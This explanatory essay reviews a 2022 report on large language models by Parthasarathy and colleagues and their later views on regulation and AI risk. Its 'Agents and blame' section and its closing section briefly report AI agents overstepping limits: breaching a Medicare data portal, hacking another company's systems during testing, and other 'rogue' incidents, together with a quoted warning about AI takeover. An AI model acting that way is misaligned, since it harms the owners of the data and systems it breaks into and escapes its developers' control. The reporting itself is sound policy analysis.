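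Okerlund and colleagues also worried that hospitals and courts might drop human interpreters once an LLM seemed good enough. Some deaf activists had a similar fear that cochlear implants, which convert sound into electrical signals for the nervous system, would lead governments to cut interpreters and deaf schools even though the implants help only partly. The better the models get in major languages, the more tempting it becomes to drop interpreters, even for patients whose languages the models handle badly.

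### Work

The 2022 report predicted that LLMs would transform most occupations without replacing them. In a one-page summary, the University of Michigan's STPP program (2022) made the safer claim that this would happen to "many occupations". The prediction was based on how earlier technologies changed the work of genetic counsellors and cashiers. Genetic counsellors used to guide families through every stage of assessing an inherited risk. Companies such as 23andMe now sell tests directly to consumers, and the counsellors who remain tend to handle complex and stressful cases. Similarly, self-checkout has left cashiers spending more time with frustrated customers.

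Programming fits the prediction well so far. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that its engineers increasingly direct and review the work, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). An AI company is hardly a typical employer, though. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. The prediction is partly borne out, but its central claim about replacement is still open because neither example shows what will happen to the number of programming jobs.

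Okerlund and colleagues made an exception for content moderation, the job of removing violent and abusive posts. They expected LLMs to eliminate this job completely. They also expected LLM companies to copy the moderation industry's division of labour, with well-paid staff in rich countries and badly paid workers elsewhere reading disturbing material. This division of labour had already begun, as LLMs created new work similar to content moderation. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI between November 2021 and February 2022, for less than $2 an hour.

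Unions were the first to organise against the technology, as the report predicted. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI.

### Authorship and trust

Many schools check students' essays with Turnitin, a program that compares them with a huge database of earlier papers and other texts. Students who want to cheat have turned to paid essay writers and online advice on avoiding detection. The authors expected LLMs to start a similar arms race and to make people suspicious of all kinds of writers. They also thought new experts might appear, just as the typewriter had led to "document examiners" who could trace a page to a particular machine.

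The arms race between students using AI and software meant to catch them began within months of ChatGPT's release. Turnitin added an AI detector in April 2023, and that July OpenAI withdrew its own detector because it was too inaccurate. Teachers can therefore suspect a student of using AI without being able to prove it, which is close to the situation described in the 2022 report.

The prediction of general suspicion has partly come true, and suspicion is strongest where people have a reason to hide their use of AI. About half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI by late November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The dispute in mathematics is over credit. Thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration that reserves it for humans, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

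The report also predicted that LLMs would fragment society more than cable news had. American networks once gave most viewers the same evening bulletin, and cable channels then offered conservatives and liberals different stories. An LLM can tailor a text to a single reader. But Okerlund and colleagues also expected a few companies to make the models. If so, people of all political views could end up consulting the same few systems, which would counteract the fragmentation. Which effect is stronger remains untested.

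### Scientific research

The report's longer case study, on science, predicted that publishers such as Elsevier would train LLMs on the papers they own and sell access with their journals. Scientists would struggle to build an open alternative, much as they had struggled to match Myriad's private data on BRCA variants. In a *Nature* interview, reprinted in Scientific American as *How Language-Generation AIs Could Transform Science*, Parthasarathy said publishers were more likely to keep control of their texts than license them. Publishers have done both. In 2024, Elsevier launched an AI research tool, and the owner of Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its content.

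Okerlund and colleagues also thought secrecy about corpora would make LLMs hard to use in research, because scholars could not tell what a result was based on. Researchers still raise this problem. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that when companies restrict information about how they build and deploy their models, they threaten the conclusions scientists draw from them.

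Editors might be tempted to use LLMs as peer reviewers, since good human reviewers are scarce and unpaid. The report predicted that a model trained on old texts would judge new work conservatively and miss what was original. Tests by the research group Epoch AI (2026), described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, give this some support. Six recent models attempted tasks from Epoch's own research. They reused existing ideas, had trouble picking out the key findings and rated their own output above better human work. These would be serious weaknesses in a reviewer, but Epoch did not ask the models to review manuscripts, so the prediction is only partly tested.

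### What the models know

The 2022 report advises developers that LLMs learn to model language, not to understand the world, and that whatever they "know" about it "is coincidental". The idea comes from Bender and colleagues, who argued that a corpus contains only the form of language, so a model trained on it has no access to meaning and no model of the world.

Mathematics has since provided a hard test. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient algebraic calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been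 drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

A system that only recombined familiar phrases might write something that looked like a proof, but it would need extraordinary luck to get every step right on a question nobody had answered before. "Coincidental" is therefore the wrong word for what these models can do. The word was doubtful even in 2022, because a model predicting the next word of a physics textbook does better if it captures some physics. Developers have also gone beyond next-word prediction and now reward models for correct answers.

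Bender and colleagues could reply that a formal proof is a matter of form, and that checking it in Lean doesn't require understanding what the symbols refer to. That would leave the philosophical question about meaning open, but it is no reason to expect the models to fail at hard intellectual work.

The practical warning has held up better than the theory behind it, and users still have good reason to check what an LLM presents as fact. In a test of factual knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

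### Agents and blame

Okerlund and colleagues described models that generate, summarise and translate text and hold conversations. Their largest omission was agents, which are models that use other software to carry out tasks by themselves. They wrote about hackers extracting personal data from an LLM, but not about an LLM breaking into somebody else's computer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

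One of the report's analogies, the Boeing 737 MAX, does help with such incidents. Boeing installed a flight-control system called MCAS without alerting regulators, then blamed the pilots after the first crash. Governments grounded the aircraft only after a second crash in 2019, by which time 346 people had died. Parthasarathy and her co-authors expected LLM developers to ignore errors at first and to deflect blame if that failed, and this prediction has been partly borne out. In the Australian case, the government did not learn of the breach until September. But OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), which is more candour than the analogy would suggest.

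The 737 MAX case could also have suggested the idea of agents. The plane's MCAS software acted on its own, pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. *What's in the Chatterbox?* uses the case to examine how a company deflects blame, but does not discuss what the software did.

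## What does Parthasarathy say about AI risk, and who should set the rules for AI?

Parthasarathy thinks that governments should regulate AI because of the harm it already does, and that the people it harms should help set the rules. She has said very little about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The most detailed proposals she has put her name to are in the 2022 report on LLMs, which makes twelve recommendations, most to the US government.

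### The rules proposed in 2022

In their first and most demanding recommendation, Okerlund and colleagues wanted a federal agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to evaluate and approve LLMs. The agency would examine how a developer had built the corpus, how diverse the texts were and how secure the data was. It would also check the model's accuracy, particularly in output about marginalised communities. Developers would have to label everything an LLM produced. Users could file public complaints, and the developer would have to explain in writing what it had done about each one.

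Apps built on LLMs would face separate scrutiny, which would be closer for apps with more consequential output. An app for patient care or criminal justice would get a more extensive evaluation than one that writes advertisements. A standards body would also publish annual evaluations of LLMs, covering bias, accuracy, security and transparency.

Agencies that regulate or use LLMs would each employ a full-time equity adviser, called the "Chief Human Rights in Tech" Officer. This person would advise on what to buy and flag problems once the technology was in use. The National Science Foundation would spend much more on LLMs and give priority to models that meet the needs of low-income and marginalised communities, developed in partnership with them. Other recommendations go well beyond AI, including a general privacy law, global labour standards for mining and other tech work, a guaranteed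 basic income and universal health care.

A separate code of conduct sets out what developers should do themselves. They should set standards for a corpus and then collect texts that meet them, instead of using a collection that somebody else assembled for another purpose. Ethics experts should review the corpus, authors should be able to opt out, and outsiders should be able to inspect it. Developers should put serious effort into maintaining old models as well as building new ones, and should design each model for a specific purpose. They should also give community organisations money and technical help to build their own models.

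The industry has mostly done the opposite. Its leading companies sell general-purpose models and keep their corpora secret. Some of the proposals also had problems. The FTC mainly pursues unfair or deceptive practices after the fact and has no power to license software, so Congress would have had to give it that power. Okerlund and colleagues don't say how diverse a corpus must be to pass. They also want to protect personal information, but a corpus gathered from the web contains it, so opening the corpus to everyone would spread it. Supervised access for regulators and researchers would avoid most of that problem.

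### What became law

Congress had not created such an approval system by December 2026. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) say that the federal government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries, and they call for a new expert agency. The European Union and several US states have passed AI laws. The table compares the main proposals of 2022 with the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027).

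| Proposal in 2022 | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval of LLMs | No; developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks | No; large developers publish their own safety frameworks |
| Closer scrutiny of consequential uses | Yes, but the main duties do not start until December 2027 | No; coverage depends on the model and the developer |
| Labels on output | Partly; developers must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it | No |
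| Public complaint system | Partly; people can complain to a national authority, which need not publish the complaint | No; developers report serious safety incidents to the state |
| Yearly independent evaluation | No | No |
| Equity advisers inside agencies | No, though existing rights bodies can demand documents | No |
| Funding for community-led models | No | No, though SB 53 provides for planning a public computing cluster |

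The EU law is the closest match. It sorts AI systems by use and treats those for hiring, credit, education and policing as high-risk. The European Commission proposed these categories in April 2021, a year before the TAP report, so the resemblance isn't evidence that TAP influenced the law. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

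The two state laws mainly address catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve something like help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. An LLM that wrongly denied benefits to thousands of families would fall outside this definition. New York's law addresses similar dangers. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

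Yearly outside checks have made some progress elsewhere. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The US Commerce Department also has an AI testing centre, which officials have renamed twice, according to Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026). Neither is the yearly public scorecard on bias and accuracy that Okerlund and colleagues had in mind.

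The 2022 proposals and the state laws therefore each omit a risk that the other covers. The proposed criteria for approving an LLM would have caught a model that misdescribes minority groups, but they include no test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to consider that weapons risk but not the misdescription of minority groups.

### The case for public participation

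Parthasarathy's case for involving the public begins with the question of who defines a problem. In *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2024), she and Jared Katzman wrote that experts who steer innovation also decide which problems are important and how people should understand and solve them. Their example is a failed project that gave computers to children. The computers were hard for the children to use and often broke, and the electricity supply was intermittent at best. Even when the computers worked, their content did little for local educational goals.

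They think designers are more likely to avoid such mistakes if marginalised communities set the agenda for AI. They cite as a better example a technology that computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University built with residents of Pittsburgh. They concede that this approach may be slower and harder to scale, but say it is more likely to benefit society. Two examples make that plausible but don't establish it, since experts working alone have also produced many useful things.

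In a column on regulation for *Science*, which the Ford School republished in May 2026, Parthasarathy calls people who are systematically harmed by poorly governed technology "sacrifice subjects". The term adapts "sacrifice zones", Steve Lerner's name for areas around heavy industry and military bases where residents suffer for the sake of industrialisation or national security.

Her main example is MiDAS, an automated system that the state of Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect unemployment fraud. (The university's data science institute of the same name is unrelated.) The state cut staff, and the number of fraud cases it detected rose fivefold. It garnished the wages of the 40,000 people the system flagged and imposed extremely high penalties. But the algorithm was flawed, and some of the people the state wrongly accused, who had recently lost their jobs, then lost their homes. A group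 of them sued and won a $20 million settlement, and the state legislature added $20.5 million, but this took nine years.

The column appeared two months after juries in California and New Mexico found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to users, including addiction and depression. Many people hoped that lawsuits would rein in technology companies as they had tobacco companies. Parthasarathy calls the courts "at best, a partial solution". Litigation is slow and expensive, starts only after the damage is done, and helps only people who can prove a direct injury. It also deals with harms one at a time. A disabled person may struggle to afford a wheelchair, lose a job to biased hiring software and depend on a device whose maker has gone out of business, and no single lawsuit would cover all three.

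She argues that ordinary regulation has a similar problem, because officials weigh a few measurable risks against a broad idea of benefit. As with research funding, she proposes bringing in social scientists, historians and the people affected. Her model is ANSES, a French agency that assesses the safety of things like pesticides and genetically modified organisms, and she sits on its Scientific Council. The agency set up a social science department in 2022 and has since invited farmers to discuss how to control bird flu, which officials usually do by killing whole flocks. The farmers may know ways to contain the virus that wouldn't ruin them.

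ANSES is a good example of how an agency can use practical knowledge, but it is less useful as a guide to AI. Farmers know their flocks better than officials do, whereas few citizens can judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. AI models also change quickly, so a panel that deliberated for a year could end up judging one that nobody used any more. Kornbluh reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace.

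These objections to Parthasarathy's proposal are weakest when the decision is about values. Citizens can judge whether a state should be allowed to seize someone's wages because software has flagged them for fraud, and the answer doesn't depend on which model the state has bought.

### Public comments since ChatGPT

Parthasarathy testified to Congress twice in 2021 about equity in energy innovation, according to CCMNT Speakers. She has spoken about generative AI mostly through the press and the university. In a 2023 statement, Ford School's *ChatGPT*, she repeated the main findings of the LLM report and said they made national and international action "even more crucial". That December she told McAlpine and Wadley (2023), in *Parthasarathy comments on one year of ChatGPT*, that steps by union leaders, the Biden administration and the EU had heartened her, though much more remained to be done.

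She also advised scientists as part of a group of experts that the National Academy of Sciences convened on the use of AI in research, according to the Ford School's *Prioritizing equity among the great challenges of AI, says Parthasarathy* (2024). She said there that technical changes to AI might address some harms, but would always lag behind new inequities without larger changes to the innovation system. She was more cheerful in another press interview, quoted by the Ford School, saying AI was "really energizing people" to think about the direction of technology and their own part in changing it.

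In March 2025 she told Al Jazeera that using AI to run the government was "a very bad idea". She said government workers had real expertise, while AI "does not, in fact, 'understand' anything", as quoted by the Ford School. Her claim about understanding is weaker, given the recent proofs in mathematics, and her conclusion doesn't need it. MiDAS is a better argument for that conclusion. An official who has to check each accusation and answer for it would protect people even if the software were very good.

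### Asteroids and magic wands

Her closest known remark on extinction is one sentence in her December 2023 statement to McAlpine and Wadley, where she said people should not treat AI "either as an asteroid coming to destroy us all or a magic wand". She said that AI "is made by and for humans" and that citizens have a crucial role in shaping it.

Parthasarathy rejects both fatalism and hype. She did not estimate how likely extinction is or say that research on it was a waste of time. Her known comments do not address the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, the May 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, or the 2026 calls for a slowdown.

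Since 2019, Parthasarathy has co-hosted *The Received Wisdom*, a podcast about science, technology and society, with Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London. Stilgoe's or a guest's views on extinction are not evidence of hers.

Her doubts about the magic wand are easier to document. They appear throughout her work on innovation policy, and she is writing a book about "tech for good" projects around the world and their consequences.

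In September 2026 she wrote that the United States "urgently needs to regulate AI" because of the risks it poses "today" to privacy, civil liberties, equality, health and the environment. This puts present harms first, but it doesn't mean she thinks talk of extinction distracts from them. Others do, including Barrett (2026), who in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* treats technology executives' apocalyptic warnings as misdirection.

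Some experimental evidence goes against the distraction argument. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

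The experiments measured what people worry about after reading headlines, not how legislators spend their time. SB 53 and the RAISE Act slightly support the distraction argument, since they include rules for catastrophes but not discrimination. But the EU dealt with catastrophes and discrimination in one law, so legislators don't have to choose between them.

One reply to Parthasarathy's asteroid remark is that many people who fear extinction agree with her that humans make AI and can shape it, which is why they ask for rules. They worry that developers may fail to control what they have made, and events in 2026 make this hard to dismiss as speculation. Barrett recounts that in July, swarms of autonomous agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the summer's incidents happened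 during research and testing, before the public had access to the models.

The 2022 rules would have done little about this. Labeling output or reviewing a medical app comes too late if the model causes harm in the laboratory, and none of the approval criteria covers what a model does when it acts on its own. SB 53 handles this better because it requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

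A break-in is still far from extinction, and the rest of the argument depends on forecasts. Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover in the next six to twelve months. Other experts disagree. But Parthasarathy objects to lawsuits because they begin only after the damage, and that objection is strongest for a disaster that would leave nobody alive to bring one.
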